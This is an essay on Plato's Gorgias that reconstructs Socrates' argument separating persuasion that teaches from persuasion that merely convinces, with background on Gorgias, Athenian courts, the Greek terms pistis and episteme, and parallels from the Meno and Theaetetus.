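# Teaching and merely convincing: two kinds of persuasion in Plato's Gorgias

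## The conversation between Socrates and Gorgias

In the opening part of Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue about public speaking, Socrates gets Gorgias, a famous teacher of the subject, to accept two claims. The first is that teaching gives people knowledge, while merely convincing them gives them a belief that may be right or wrong, and that speeches in courts and assemblies merely convince. The second is that when a crowd finds an orator more convincing than a doctor, the doctor has knowledge that both the orator and the crowd lack.

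The conversation with Gorgias fills only the first part of the dialogue. Socrates then argues with Polus, Gorgias's pupil, about whether orators have any real power, and after that, at much greater length, with Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian who thinks the stronger should rule and take more. In *Plato Gorgias*, a Binghamton University guide for students, Andrew Scholtz compares the dialogue to a play in three acts.

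### Gorgias of Leontini

Gorgias was a historical person from Leontini, a Greek city in eastern Sicily. According to *Gorgias of Leontini and Plato's Gorgias* (2024), a chapter in a critical guide edited by J. Clerk Shaw, he was born around 485 BCE and may have lived 109 years. He made his name in Athens in 427, when Leontini was at war with its larger neighbour Syracuse and sent him at the head of an embassy to ask for help. The Athenians sent twenty ships. Thucydides reports the embassy in the *History of the Peloponnesian War* (translated by C. F. Smith, 1919) but doesn't name Gorgias, so the evidence for his part in it comes from other writers, including Plato. In Plato's *Hippias Major* (available on Perseus, an online library of classical texts), Socrates recalls that people thought Gorgias spoke excellently before the Assembly, and that he also earned a great deal of money from Athenians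 by giving displays and teaching the young.

Gorgias was one of the sophists, travelling teachers who charged for instruction. Kahn (1998), in *Sophists*, calls persuasive speaking for assemblies and law courts the most important thing they taught. Diodorus Siculus, a historian of the first century BCE quoted in the newsletter *Plato on "Therapy" and "Flattery"*, put Gorgias's fee at a hundred minas. That is ten thousand drachmas, or about thirty years' wages for a skilled workman earning roughly a drachma a day, which is hard to believe. *Wisdom for Sale* treats ancient talk of sophists' fees as accusation, to be read with care, and points out that Plato never has Socrates condemn the practice outright. The fees still matter for reading the dialogue, because Gorgias is describing his art in front of possible customers and has every reason to make it sound impressive. Socrates remarks that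 some of the people in the house probably want to become Gorgias's pupils (455c).

In one ancient story, the historical Gorgias reads Plato's dialogue and remarks that he never said or heard any of it. The story is probably an invention, and the chapter in Shaw's guide gives good reasons to think Plato knew Gorgias's views. In the *Encomium of Helen*, a speech that survives, Gorgias calls speech a "mighty potentate" and compares its effect on the soul to that of drugs on the body. In Plato's *Philebus*, a speaker says he often heard Gorgias claim that persuasion makes everything its slave willingly and without force. The character in the *Gorgias* talks in much the same way. These similarities don't prove that the historical Gorgias would have given the particular answers Plato writes for him.

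### The text and how to find a place in it

Plato probably wrote the *Gorgias* in the earlier 380s BCE, some forty years after the embassy and more than ten years after an Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death. Gorgias may still have been alive, though very old. It is less clear when Plato meant the conversation to take place, but the arguments do not depend on the date. *Sophistic Method and Practice* (2020) counts only one known visit by Gorgias to Athens, which makes 427 the natural guess, and Binghamton University's guide gives that year as a certainty. James Nichols, who translated the dialogue, thinks nobody can fix a date because the clues conflict, and he seems to be right. The speakers mention Pericles, who died in 429, as recently dead, but they also discuss Archelaus of Macedon, who took his throne around 413, as a current ruler.

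References such as "452e" use the page numbers of an edition of Plato published in 1578 by the printer Henri Estienne, whose Latin name was Stephanus. The number gives the page, and the letter, from a to e, gives the section of the page. Modern editions and translations print both in the margin, so readers can find the same sentence in any of them. The *Gorgias* runs from 447a to 527e, and Polus interrupts the conversation with Gorgias at 461b. Perseus has part of W. R. M. Lamb's English translation with every number and letter marked.

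### Courts and Assembly

The courts and political assemblies where Gorgias's pupils wanted to win were very different from modern ones. An Athenian jury had hundreds of members, and about five hundred men heard the case against Socrates. Jurors were ordinary citizens over thirty, chosen by lot from volunteers. A magistrate presided but did not rule on points of law or sum up the evidence, and no expert judge guided the jurors. Prosecutor and defendant each gave a set speech on his own behalf, sometimes one he had bought from a professional writer and learnt by heart. A water clock, a pot with a small spout near the bottom, limited how long each could talk. The jurors then voted by secret ballot without discussing the case.

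The whole trial took a day at most, even when the defendant's life was at stake. In a note on Plato's text, Nichols cites the *Apology*, Plato's version of Socrates' defence speech. In it, Socrates blames his failure to persuade the jury on having too little time, and praises the practice elsewhere of giving a capital case several days.

The Assembly was a meeting of the adult male citizens, several thousand of them on an ordinary day, held in the open air on a hill called the Pnyx. It decided on war, treaties, public works and the choice of generals. Any citizen could speak, and those present voted by show of hands. A Council of five hundred, whose members served for a year, prepared its agenda. Athens had no property qualification for taking part, so a speaker in either place faced an audience of very mixed education. He had to win over a majority in a single session, and many of his listeners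 would have known little about the matter beyond what the speakers told them.

### The Greek words

The argument depends on four words. *Peitho* is persuasion, bringing someone to accept something by speaking to them. The Greek word is broader than the English one, and in the *Gorgias* it includes teaching. *Pistis* is conviction, the state of someone a speaker has won over, who may be right or wrong. The two words share a root, so a Greek speaker would find it natural that *peitho* produces *pistis*. Translators often write "belief" for *pistis*, as Nichols does and as Lamb does in his version of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925).

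*Episteme* is knowledge, the state of someone who has learnt. It cannot be false, and many scholars think it requires understanding why something is so, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. *Doxa*, opinion, is Plato's usual general word for belief, true or false. Socrates uses *pistis* when he separates the two kinds of persuasion, but elsewhere in the dialogue he also uses *doxa* for a state that falls short of knowledge.

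An orator (*rhetor*) is a person trained to persuade courts, councils and assemblies. The Greek word also covered politicians who led by speaking. The name of the orator's art, *rhetorike*, first appears in surviving Greek in this dialogue, at 448d.

### From "speech" to "the just and the unjust"

Socrates arrives late, after Gorgias has finished a display of speaking and invited questions on any subject. Gorgias says nobody has asked him anything new for years (448a). Socrates wants to know what the power of Gorgias's art is, and what Gorgias professes and teaches, rather than hear a second performance (447c). Polus answers for his teacher that the art is the finest there is. Socrates objects that Polus was asked what the art is, not how good it is (448e).

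Gorgias then takes over. He says that his art is rhetoric, that he is an orator, and that he can make other people orators too (449a-b). He agrees to keep his answers short.

Socrates asks Gorgias what rhetoric is about, as weaving is about making clothes, and Gorgias answers "speeches" (449e). This was an obvious reply for a man of his profession, since the sophists called their own art *logos*, speech, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gorgias*. But doctors also speak about diseases, and physical trainers about the condition of bodies. If an art counts as rhetoric because it deals in speeches, then medicine is rhetoric. Gorgias also grants that rhetoric makes people able to understand the things they speak about (449e), which is hard to reconcile with his later boast that he can out-persuade doctors.

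Gorgias fairly replies to the point about medicine that doctors and trainers work mainly with their hands, while rhetoric does everything through speech (450b-c). Socrates accepts that some arts, such as painting, can be practised in silence, but he shows that this distinction is not enough to set rhetoric apart. Arithmetic and geometry also work almost wholly through speech, and Gorgias does not want to call arithmetic rhetoric (450d-e). Gorgias has described only the means his art uses. Arithmetic uses the same means but also has a subject, the odd and the even, just as astronomy has the movements of the sun, moon and stars. Socrates therefore asks what the subject of rhetoric is.

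Gorgias says that rhetoric deals with "the greatest of human affairs, Socrates, and the best" (451d). Like Polus earlier, he praises rhetoric instead of answering the question, and he does not say which affairs he means. Socrates quotes a drinking song that ranks health first, beauty second and honest wealth third. He then imagines a doctor, a trainer and a moneymaker, any of whom could have given Gorgias's answer, each insisting that his own art produces the greatest good (452a-c).

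When Socrates presses him to name the good that he himself produces, Gorgias finally answers that it is the ability to persuade by speech, whether the audience is judges in a court, councillors in the Council, or citizens in the Assembly or any other political gathering (452e). He says this ability gives its owner freedom and rule over others in his own city. The doctor and the trainer will be his slaves, and the moneymaker will turn out to be making money for the man who can persuade the multitude.

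Socrates sums this up by calling rhetoric a "producer of persuasion" (453a, in Lamb's translation). Nichols uses "craftsman" instead of "producer", which keeps the link to the preceding discussion, where Socrates asks what each of the rival craftsmen makes. Socrates then asks whether rhetoric can do anything to its hearers besides persuade them, and Gorgias says no.

Gorgias concedes a lot when he agrees that rhetoric is a "producer of persuasion" and does nothing else. In the *Encomium of Helen*, the real Gorgias says that speeches also cause grief, joy, fear and courage, and he could have said so here. The phrase itself may not have been his. Some later writers credit him with it, but in the dialogue Socrates proposes it and Gorgias agrees. The collection of ancient evidence in Simon Fraser University's *Gorgias* includes a fuller definition "according to Gorgias" that contains the same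 words, but it reports that scholars since the nineteenth century have suspected the definition's author of piecing it together from Plato.

Socrates uses a comparison to show that "producer of persuasion" is still too broad a definition of rhetoric. Suppose someone asks who the painter Zeuxis is and is told that he is the one who paints living figures. That answer would be enough if Zeuxis were the only painter, but others paint figures too, so the questioner can fairly ask which figures he paints, and where (453c-d). Similarly, if any other art persuades, calling rhetoric a producer of persuasion identifies the kind of art it is but doesn't distinguish it from others of that kind.

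Gorgias readily agrees that teachers persuade (453d), so oratory is not the only art that does. In the wide sense of *peitho*, an arithmetic teacher persuades a class that seven is odd, because the pupils did not accept it before the lesson and do afterwards, though we would not normally call this persuasion in English. Arithmetic therefore also produces persuasion, of a kind that teaches, about the odd and the even (453e-454a). Much of the later argument depends on this step, because if Gorgias had kept "persuasion" for what orators do, Socrates would have had no common heading under which to compare teaching and oratory.

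As in his Zeuxis example, Socrates now asks Gorgias to be more specific about what kind of persuasion rhetoric produces, and about what. Gorgias replies that it produces the kind found in law courts and other crowds, about what is just and unjust (454b).

This time the answer may be too narrow. It suits the courts, where the question was whether someone had done wrong. It suits the Assembly less well, because members spent much of their time debating whether a war or a harbour was a good idea. It leaves out display speeches, which make up most of Gorgias's surviving work. It also does not fit what Gorgias believed about his art, if Cicero is to be trusted. In a passage in the Simon Fraser University collection, Cicero reports Gorgias's view that an orator could speak best of all on any topic. Plato's character says nearly the same a few pages later (457a). Nichols suggests that Gorgias made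 the narrower claim because he had to answer briefly, and perhaps also because he wanted to advertise the courtroom skills that students most sought.

The conclusions Socrates goes on to draw about rhetoric apply primarily to speeches about right and wrong before a large audience, and extending them to everything an orator might say requires further argument. Gorgias has said where orators persuade people and what they persuade them about, but not what kind of persuasion they use. Socrates gets him to answer that by asking whether having learnt something is the same as being convinced of it.

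## The argument that learning and being convinced are different

Gorgias answers that having learnt something and being convinced of it are different (454d). Socrates says he is right, gives a short proof, and uses the result to divide persuasion into two kinds. The exchange takes less than a page and Gorgias mostly replies in a few words, so it is easy to overlook how much he grants. Together with the steps about teaching just before it, the argument in Plato runs like this:

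1. Anyone who teaches something persuades the person who learns it (453d).
2. There is such a thing as having learnt, and such a thing as being convinced (454c-d).
3. A conviction can be true or false (454d).
4. Knowledge cannot be false (454d).
5. So knowledge and conviction are not the same thing (454d).
6. People who have learnt and people who are convinced have both undergone persuasion (454e).
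7. So there are two kinds of persuasion, one that gives conviction without knowledge and one that gives knowledge (454e).
8. In law courts and other large gatherings, on questions of right and wrong, rhetoric produces the kind that gives conviction without knowledge (454e).
9. So an orator makes these audiences believe things about right and wrong, and does not teach them (455a).

Steps 5, 7 and 9 are conclusions. Gorgias grants the other steps without asking for a reason. Socrates offers one reason at the end, that an orator could hardly teach so many people such important things in a short time, and Gorgias grants that too.

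The argument also needs the unstated premise that whoever has learnt something knows it, because Socrates asks whether learning (*mathesis*) is the same as conviction, but in steps 3 and 4 he compares conviction with knowledge (*episteme*). The two terms are easy to confuse. Schoonderwoerd (2017), in *Between truth, knowledge and belief*, a thesis on the history of the word *pistis*, reports Socrates as denying that there is false *mathesis*, but the Greek word at that point is *episteme*.

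Gorgias would probably have granted the missing premise. At 460b he accepts much the same idea about whole professions, agreeing that someone who has learnt carpentry is a carpenter and someone who has learnt medicine is a doctor. In everyday English, a pupil can learn something false from a clearly written textbook, but in the sense Socrates needs, that pupil has neither learnt nor been taught anything.

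### The arithmetic lesson

Step 1 rests on the example of arithmetic. Plato does not describe a lesson, but we can imagine one. A teacher tells a class that seven is odd, lays out seven pebbles, pairs them off and points to the one left over. A child who follows this accepts that seven is odd, can test nine or twelve the same way, and no longer has to take the teacher's word for it.

Gorgias agrees with some enthusiasm that teachers persuade. In Nichols's translation, he says that a teacher "persuades most of all" (453d). Taken literally, this means that teachers persuade more than orators do, even though he has just named persuasion as the whole business of his own art. In Lamb's translation, he says only that teachers most certainly do persuade, and this may be all he means.

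Arithmetic is a very favourable example for Socrates, because nobody disputes the answer and the child can check it by hand. Jurors deciding whether a killing was justified have no such way to check their answer. So the example shows that some persuasion leaves people with knowledge, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could do the same for questions of justice. Someone who doubted that there is any knowledge of justice could accept everything down to step 7 and then say that conviction is the most that any speech on the subject could produce. Step 8 would still be true on that view, but it wouldn't be a criticism of orators, since nobody else could do better.

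Suppose a second child in the class is daydreaming while the teacher pairs off the pebbles, and accepts that seven is odd because the teacher said so. The teacher has taught one child and merely convinced the other with the same words. Socrates defines the two kinds of persuasion by the state they leave the hearer in, so one speech can produce both kinds in different hearers, though he talks as if each art produced only one. A court speech might in principle teach a juror who can follow every inference in it while merely convincing another juror.

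Plato did not always accept step 1. Jessica Moss, in *Plato on Pistis*, points out that in the *Theaetetus* and the *Timaeus* he contrasts teaching with persuasion, whereas in the *Gorgias* he treats teaching as the better kind of persuasion. Schoonderwoerd suggests that a Platonist might want to separate the two because in the *Meno* Socrates says that people acquire knowledge by recollecting what their souls already have, and if so, no speaker puts it there by persuading them.

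Not much of the argument depends on this, though. As Moss also notes, in all these passages Plato contrasts what teaching produces with what an inferior sort of persuasion produces, whether or not he calls teaching persuasion. If teaching is not persuasion, step 7 has to go, because teaching and convincing are no longer two kinds of one thing. But Socrates could still say that the teacher's pupils end up with knowledge and the orator's audience doesn't.

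### What the true-or-false test proves

Steps 3 to 5 form a short, valid argument. If two things are identical, whatever is true of one is true of the other. Some convictions are false, but no knowledge is false, so conviction and knowledge are different things.

To avoid this conclusion, Gorgias would have to deny step 3 or step 4, and both are hard to deny. A relativist, who thinks that whatever someone believes is true for that person, would reject step 3. That would be an odd position for Gorgias, who trained courtroom speakers, because when prosecutor and defendant tell incompatible stories and each convinces part of the jury, some of the jurors have to be wrong. People do sometimes say things like "everyone knew the ship was unsinkable", which seems to count against step 4, but they say it with a certain irony and would not insist that the passengers really knew.

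The conclusion is weaker than it looks, however. If a juror votes guilty because the prosecutor has convinced him, and the defendant did commit the crime, then the juror's conviction is true. The conclusion does not settle whether he also knows that the defendant is guilty.

Steps 3 and 4 leave open whether knowledge is anything more than true conviction. According to these steps, some convictions are false but nothing that people know is false, so the set of all convictions differs from the set of everything people know. The two sets would still differ in this way if what people know were simply their true convictions.

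The same argument distinguishes any group from a part of it. Sheep can be black or white, and white sheep are never black, so sheep and white sheep are not the same. But it does not follow that a white sheep has any quality beyond being a sheep and being white.

This matters for step 7. The test establishes that some persuasion gives conviction without knowledge, since anyone who persuades a jury of something false leaves the jurors convinced but ignorant. But orators sometimes persuade juries of the truth, and Socrates wants to count those cases as conviction without knowledge too, so he needs the further premise that someone can be convinced of a truth without knowing it. Plato argues for this premise in the *Meno* and the *Theaetetus*, but in the *Gorgias* Socrates relies on it without argument.

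Socrates may hint that a true opinion without a reason is less than knowledge when he introduces the test. Gorgias says he thinks that learning and conviction are different, and Socrates replies that Gorgias thinks rightly and will know it from what comes next (454d). Lamb translates the verb as "prove" and Nichols as "perceive", but the Greek, *gnose*, is a verb for knowing. Socrates may therefore mean that Gorgias has a true opinion, and that the reason he is about to hear will turn it into knowledge. That reason cannot itself show that a true opinion without a reason is less than knowledge. The verb is also an ordinary one for realising something, much like "you'll see", so it would be rash to build a theory on it.

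The wording of step 7 suggests that a person can be convinced of something and also know it. In Nichols's translation, the first kind of persuasion "provides belief without knowing", and "without knowing" would add little if conviction always ruled out knowledge. On this reading, the child with the pebbles is convinced that seven is odd and also knows it, while the orator's audience is only convinced, which is why "merely" is the right word for what the orator does. Gorgias leaves out the qualification when he answers that rhetoric produces the kind of persuasion from which belief comes. Socrates restores the contrast in the next line by saying that such persuasion does not teach.

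### Whether someone who knows could have been wrong

Lamb's translation makes the contrast look sharper than it is. In his version, the second kind of persuasion gives "sure knowledge" (454e). The Greek, which Moss prints in a note, has only *episteme*, and Nichols translates it as "knowledge". Adding "sure" changes the argument because it suggests that a person who knows something could not have been mistaken about it, whereas Socrates has said only that there is no false knowledge.

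These are different claims. The winner of a race must have finished first, but it doesn't follow that the winner was bound to win. In the same way, if a doctor knows that a patient has pleurisy, then the patient must have pleurisy, since otherwise the doctor would only have thought so. But it doesn't follow that the doctor was bound to be right. The symptoms might mislead one time in fifty, and this might be one of the other forty-nine. The necessity belongs to the whole sentence "if someone knows that something is so, then it is so", not to the fact that the person knows or to the person's powers of judgement.

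The test needs only the weaker claim, and Socrates would have trouble with the stronger one. If people know only what they could not possibly have been wrong about, then doctors know very little about their patients. Medicine would then fall on the same side of the division as rhetoric, but Socrates is about to use the doctor as his example of someone who knows.

Plato may still have believed the stronger claim. The chapter on Gorgias in Shaw's guide describes knowledge in the dialogue as stable and infallible, and belief as changeable and prone to error. This description covers the dialogue as a whole and goes well beyond what Gorgias agrees to at 454d.

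Scholars disagree about a related problem in Plato's portrait of Socrates. In the *Apology*, Socrates says that he has no knowledge of what is fine and good (21d), but he also says he knows that it is evil and shameful to do injustice and to disobey a superior (29b). Gregory Vlastos tried to remove the contradiction by giving "know" two senses. On his reading, Socrates denies having certain and infallible knowledge but claims knowledge in a weaker sense, meaning a belief that has survived his method of cross-questioning people. Vlastos argued that because this method can go wrong, it yields knowledge only in the weaker sense.

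*Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge* (1987), a reply to Vlastos's article of the same name, rejects the last step with a comparison to car repairs. Everybody knows that garages are unreliable, but someone who says that the car has finally been fixed still means "fixed" in the ordinary sense, not "uncertainly fixed". A cautious owner can say "I think it's fixed", just as a cautious Socrates can say "I think I know". Socrates would then be doubting whether he has reached knowledge, while using the word "knowledge" in its usual sense.

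The comparison suits 454d well, since a fallible teacher or method can leave a pupil with knowledge when it works. But *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge* also argues that Socrates treats the little he does know as fixed and secure, so the paper does not support a modest view of knowledge in Plato. It cites the *Meno*, where Socrates says that knowledge stays put while even true opinions can slip away. The true-or-false test does not measure this stability either, because a belief can be true and later be lost.

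### Why rhetoric ends up on the side of conviction

Even if every step down to 7 is sound, the argument doesn't establish what happens in a law court. Gorgias could have answered the question at 454e the other way, and said that a good speech in court leaves the jurors knowing what is just, without contradicting anything he had agreed to so far. He would have been claiming the better of the two kinds of persuasion for his art.

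So step 8 depends on Gorgias's own answer, which in Lamb's translation begins "Obviously, I presume". Socrates has not argued for it when Gorgias gives it. The only support comes afterwards, in the remark about the short time (455a), which Socrates softens with an "I take it". That remark concerns the conditions under which orators speak, so it would apply to anyone speaking in the same place, including a person with perfect knowledge of justice. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, infers that Socrates' position rules out teaching a large crowd in practice, in settings like the courts and the Assembly, but not in principle.

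The argument also doesn't show that producing conviction without knowledge is bad. Nichols observes in a note that Socrates often says he lacks knowledge and denies that he teaches anyone, so he too could count as someone who persuades without teaching. Evidence from the *Apology* suggests that he might be one. In step 8 Socrates only puts rhetoric in a category, though readers who know that he openly attacks it later in the dialogue tend to read that attack into this step.

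Gorgias chooses one of the two options Socrates gives him, but logically he did not have to. He could have said that an orator who lays out the law and the evidence clearly will teach the jurors who can follow and convince the rest. He could also have said that the two kinds do not cover every case, because a juror who has weighed good evidence on both sides is better off than one who has accepted a story without question, even if neither strictly knows.

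However, there are signs that the answer came naturally to him. The chapter in Shaw's guide collects passages in which the historical Gorgias draws much the same contrast in his own speeches. In the *Encomium of Helen*, he says that if everyone remembered the past, understood the present and foresaw the future, speech would not deceive people as it does. But on most subjects, he says, most people have only opinion to guide them, and opinion is slippery and insecure (11). The *Defence of Palamedes* is written for a hero of the Trojan War whom Odysseus has falsely accused of treason. Palamedes asks Odysseus whether the accusation is based on exact knowledge or mere opinion, and tells him that people who know deserve trust, unlike people who only have opinions (22-24). At the end he says that the jurors' decision would be easy if words could make plain what really happened. Since words cannot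 do that, he asks the jurors to take their time (35).

That is very close to what the character in the dialogue concedes, including the worry about time. It is weak evidence of what Gorgias himself believed. Palamedes is a defendant who wants the jurors to hesitate, the *Encomium* is a playful piece, and the chapter in Shaw's guide claims only that Gorgias voiced these ideas. Still, Plato did not have to invent an orator who would say that courtroom speeches do not give people knowledge.

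The same passage of the *Encomium* would have given Gorgias a reason to object much earlier. He says there that everyone who persuades anyone of anything does it by making up a false speech. If he had maintained this in the dialogue, he could not have agreed that an arithmetic teacher persuades a class that seven is odd, and the argument would have stopped at step 1.

A few pages later, Socrates asks what happens if a new pupil does not know what is just and unjust, and Gorgias replies that the pupil will learn these things too from him (460a). Gorgias evidently thinks that people can learn about justice, so he may have understood his concession to be only that an orator cannot teach it to hundreds of jurors in one speech. Conceding this did him little harm with possible customers, who would be paying him to help them win.

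### What conviction is

So far "conviction" has meant the state of someone a speaker has won over, whether rightly or wrongly. The argument needs only this definition, but it leaves unclear what is going on in the convinced person and whether *pistis* is a special state or just another name for belief.

Moss argues that *pistis* is a special kind of belief that consists in trusting what an informant says. She is mainly interested in the *Republic*, where Plato ranks four states of mind along a divided line and calls the second lowest *pistis*, but she bases her argument on the whole history of the word.

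Before Plato, *pistis* was not an established name for a state of belief. According to Moss, its older uses fall into two pairs. In the first, a *pistis* is a pledge or the trust that a pledge creates. Herodotus describes people who give each other a *pistis* by drinking from one another's hands. In the second, a *pistis* is evidence or proof, or the confidence that the proof creates. Athenian orators used the word this way for the testimony of witnesses. Schoonderwoerd, who surveyed early authors, counts fourteen uses of the noun in Herodotus. The standard translation has "pledge" for twelve of them and "trust" for two.

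Moss thinks that the two pairs are one. People trust someone to do something in particular. In Herodotus, the musician Arion hires a Corinthian ship because he trusts Corinthians more than anyone else to get him safely to his destination. But people can also trust someone as a source of information, which is the same as believing them. Herodotus uses the same verb when he says that the Greeks at Troy did not believe the Trojans, though the Trojans were telling the truth. Trusting a source is close to trusting what it says. Just as trusting a brake means relying on it to stop the car, trusting a statement means relying on it to be true, which is the same as believing it. A proof and a pledge are therefore both guarantees that invite trust, a proof in a statement and a pledge in a person.

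Her best example from Plato is in the last book of the *Republic* (601d-602a). A flute-player knows from use which flutes play well. He reports this to the flute-maker and tells him what kind to make, and the maker trusts him and does so. Socrates says that the player has knowledge, while the maker will have correct *pistis* about what makes a flute good or bad, because he spends time with someone who knows and has to listen to him. The maker may be right about every flute in his workshop, but he is right because he has taken the player's word for it.

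The passage in the *Gorgias* fits the same pattern, with the orator in the place of the flute-player. The orator tells the jurors how things stand, they take his word for it, and the state they end up in is *pistis*. One large difference is that the flute-player knows what he is talking about, while the orator may not. Moss also cites a line near the end of the dialogue, where Socrates says he has heard a myth about the judgement of the dead and trusts that it is true (524a). Socrates uses the verb that corresponds to *pistis* for a belief based on hearsay.

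The rival view is that *pistis* at 454d simply means belief, and that Plato could just as well have written *doxa*. Schoonderwoerd reads the flute-maker passage this way, treating "correct *pistis*" as a synonym for "correct *doxa*", the phrase Plato uses in the *Meno*. Moss sets out much of the evidence for this reading herself. A few lines after attributing correct *pistis* to the flute-maker, Socrates uses "correct *doxa*" for the state that comes from listening to someone who knows. In the *Theaetetus* and the *Timaeus*, Plato uses *doxa* for what persuasion produces. In the *Timaeus* he also suggests that all *doxa* comes from persuasion, and if so, coming from persuasion cannot distinguish *pistis* from other beliefs.

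Plato's swapping of *pistis* and *doxa* in the *Republic* does not settle much. Someone can call the same animal a spaniel and then a dog without thinking that the words mean the same, and Moss allows that *pistis* may be one kind of *doxa*. A small point in her favour is that Socrates switches to *doxa* in the *Gorgias* when he says that false belief is the worst thing that can happen to a person, with no particular speaker in view (458a-b). But Plato may have picked *pistis* at 454d just because it sounds like the product of *peitho*, the word for persuasion. Moss finds only four places where Plato clearly uses the noun for a state of belief, and one of them, the divided line, does not mention any informant. This is weak evidence for a technical meaning, though she explains well why the word came naturally to Plato.

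A harder problem for Moss's account is how far "trust" extends. Orators argue as well as asking juries to take their word, and a juror who distrusts the speaker may still find the argument convincing. Moss can cover this case because she holds that people can trust an argument as well as a person, and can even trust their own minds, as Socrates does in the *Philebus*. But the child with the pebbles also trusts an argument, and trusts her own counting. If trust includes all of that, it no longer separates the convinced person from the one who has learnt. Limiting trust to taking another person's word would separate them clearly, but would leave out much of what orators do.

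For the argument in the *Gorgias*, it is safer to use the plain definition, without trust. The true-or-false test works equally well on either reading of the word. The flute-maker is still useful because the test cannot settle his case. His conviction is true and comes from someone who knows, yet Socrates says without argument that the flute-maker does not have knowledge.

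## What knowledge adds to a true belief

The points Gorgias agrees to at 454d-e don't explain what a correctly convinced person, such as the flute-maker, is missing. Plato addresses this question in the *Meno*, using directions for a journey and a geometry lesson, and in the *Theaetetus*, using a jury that reaches the right verdict about a crime.

### The road to Larissa

Meno was a young aristocrat from Thessaly, in northern Greece, and an admirer of Gorgias. Near the start of Plato's *Meno* (trans. Sophie Grace Chappell), Socrates jokes that Gorgias came to the Thessalian city of Larissa and turned everyone in the region into lovers of wisdom. Towards the end, Socrates uses the road to Larissa as an example (97a-b, trans. Lamb, 1924). One man has walked to Larissa and can lead others there. Another has never made the journey but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says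 the second man will be just as good a guide as the first.

Meno objects that the man who knows will always find the way, while the man with a correct opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always correct will always be right. Meno then wonders why people value knowledge more than correct opinion, and whether the two differ at all (97c-d).

Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures were so lifelike that they ran away unless tied up. True opinions do nothing but good while they stay, he says, but they soon escape from the soul unless someone ties them down by *aitias logismos* (98a). Lamb translates the phrase as "causal reasoning". *Text Analysis Presentation*, an assignment for Haslanger's ancient philosophy course, uses a version that has "an account of the reason why". Once tied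 down, true opinions become knowledge and stay put. Socrates says that he is partly guessing here, but that one of the few things he would claim to know is that correct opinion and knowledge differ (98b).

His argument in the *Gorgias* needs this premise, that someone can be convinced of a truth without knowing it. He also concedes that for practical purposes a true conviction is as good as knowledge for as long as it lasts, which the *Gorgias* might lead readers to forget. If a speech convinces jurors that a guilty man is guilty, and they vote that way, their verdict is no worse than one based on knowledge. But they may not stay convinced. In an Athenian trial the defendant spoke after the prosecutor, so jurors whom the prosecutor had rightly convinced could change their minds before they voted.

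A true opinion can last without being knowledge. A stubborn man who has heard the right directions to Larissa may never lose his true opinion, but only because he refuses to listen to anyone who contradicts it. Socrates says that working out the reason ties a true opinion down, and he lists becoming knowledge and staying put as separate results of the tying.

The road to Larissa is a poor example of working out a reason. The man who has walked it knows the way because he has been there, and he doesn't need to know why the road runs where it does. If a stranger at a fork tells him to turn left, he may remember that he crossed a bridge on the right. That gives him a reason to believe that the right-hand road is the one to take, but it doesn't explain why that road leads to Larissa. Plato may have wanted the example only to show that correct opinion is good enough for getting somewhere. Socrates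 refers Meno back to what they agreed about a geometry lesson earlier in the conversation when he describes the tying.

### Doubling a square

In that lesson, Socrates draws a square with sides two feet long and questions one of Meno's slaves, who has never studied geometry (82b-85d). The square has an area of four square feet. Socrates asks how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

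The slave answers at once that the side must be twice as long. Socrates extends the drawing, and the slave sees that a side of 4 gives an area of 4 × 4 = 16, when he needed 8. Since 8 is more than 4 and less than 16, the side must be longer than 2 and shorter than 4. He tries 3, but 3 × 3 = 9, which is still too big. He then swears that he doesn't know (84a).

Guessing more numbers would not have helped the slave much, because the length he needs is the square root of 8, about 2.83, which no fraction gives exactly. Socrates has already told him that he can point to the line if he would rather not count. Socrates now joins four copies of the original square into a large square with sides of 4, and draws a diagonal across each so that the four diagonals form a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts a small square into two halves with an area of 2. The tilted square contains four of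 these halves, so its area is 8. The slave agrees that the side they wanted is the diagonal of the original square (85b).

Socrates says that the slave has true opinions about this but not yet knowledge. The opinions have only just stirred in him, as in a dream. If someone asks him the same things many times and in many ways, Socrates says, he will come to know them as exactly as anyone does (85c-d).

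This is a demanding standard. The slave has followed a proof and seen for himself why his first two answers fail, so he understands his answer better than most jurors understand a verdict. If he still lacks knowledge, the child who watches her teacher pair off seven pebbles may also have only a true opinion after one lesson, although her case looked like a plain example of teaching.

Plato gives no examples of the further questions, but some are easy to imagine. Someone could ask the slave to double a square with sides of 3, whose area is 9, and see whether he expects the square on its diagonal to have an area of 18. Someone could also ask him for a square half the size of the large one. A pupil who had only memorised "use the diagonal" might be stuck, but one who understood the construction could find the answer in the same drawing, because the tilted square has an area of 8 and the large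 square around it an area of 16. Or a confident visitor could insist that the square with an area of 8 has sides of 3 after all, and the slave would have to explain why that is wrong. These questions would show whether he can apply the reason to new cases and use it to defend his answer.

They would also take time, and the learner would have to do some of the talking. Socrates' remark in the *Gorgias* about the short time (455a) seems to imply that a longer speech might teach a jury. If knowledge takes the kind of questioning that the slave still needs, no speech would be long enough, because a speaker facing five hundred silent jurors cannot find out which of them have followed him or where the others went wrong. Plato does not connect the two passages himself, but the slave's lesson helps explain the remark about time.

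Socrates jokes about public speaking in the middle of the lesson. He says that the slave, before discovering his mistake, would gladly have told large crowds, again and again, that a square with double the area needs a side of double the length (84b-c). The joke is aimed at Meno, who has just complained that he used to give fine speeches about virtue to large audiences and now can't say what virtue is (80b).

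Many readers suspect that Socrates is doing the slave's thinking for him. Longworth (2015), in *Learning from Theaetetus*, a draft chapter on whether people can gain knowledge by accepting what others tell them, calls Socrates' questions notoriously leading. The complaint is fair about the last stage, where Socrates draws the diagonals and the slave mostly agrees, but less fair about the first two. In those, the slave proposed the sides of 4 and 3 himself and gave them up because the areas came out wrong, so he was not simply accepting what Socrates suggested.

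Socrates explains the slave's success as recollection of what the slave's soul learnt before he was born. Readers can reject that theory and still see a difference between being told that the diagonal is the answer and being able to show that it is.

### The jury that gets it right

Plato returned to the subject in the *Theaetetus*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates to about 369 BCE, roughly fifteen years after the *Gorgias*. Theaetetus, a young mathematician, proposes that knowledge is simply true belief. Socrates replies that a whole profession is evidence against this, since orators and litigants persuade people without teaching them, by making them believe whatever the speakers want (201a).

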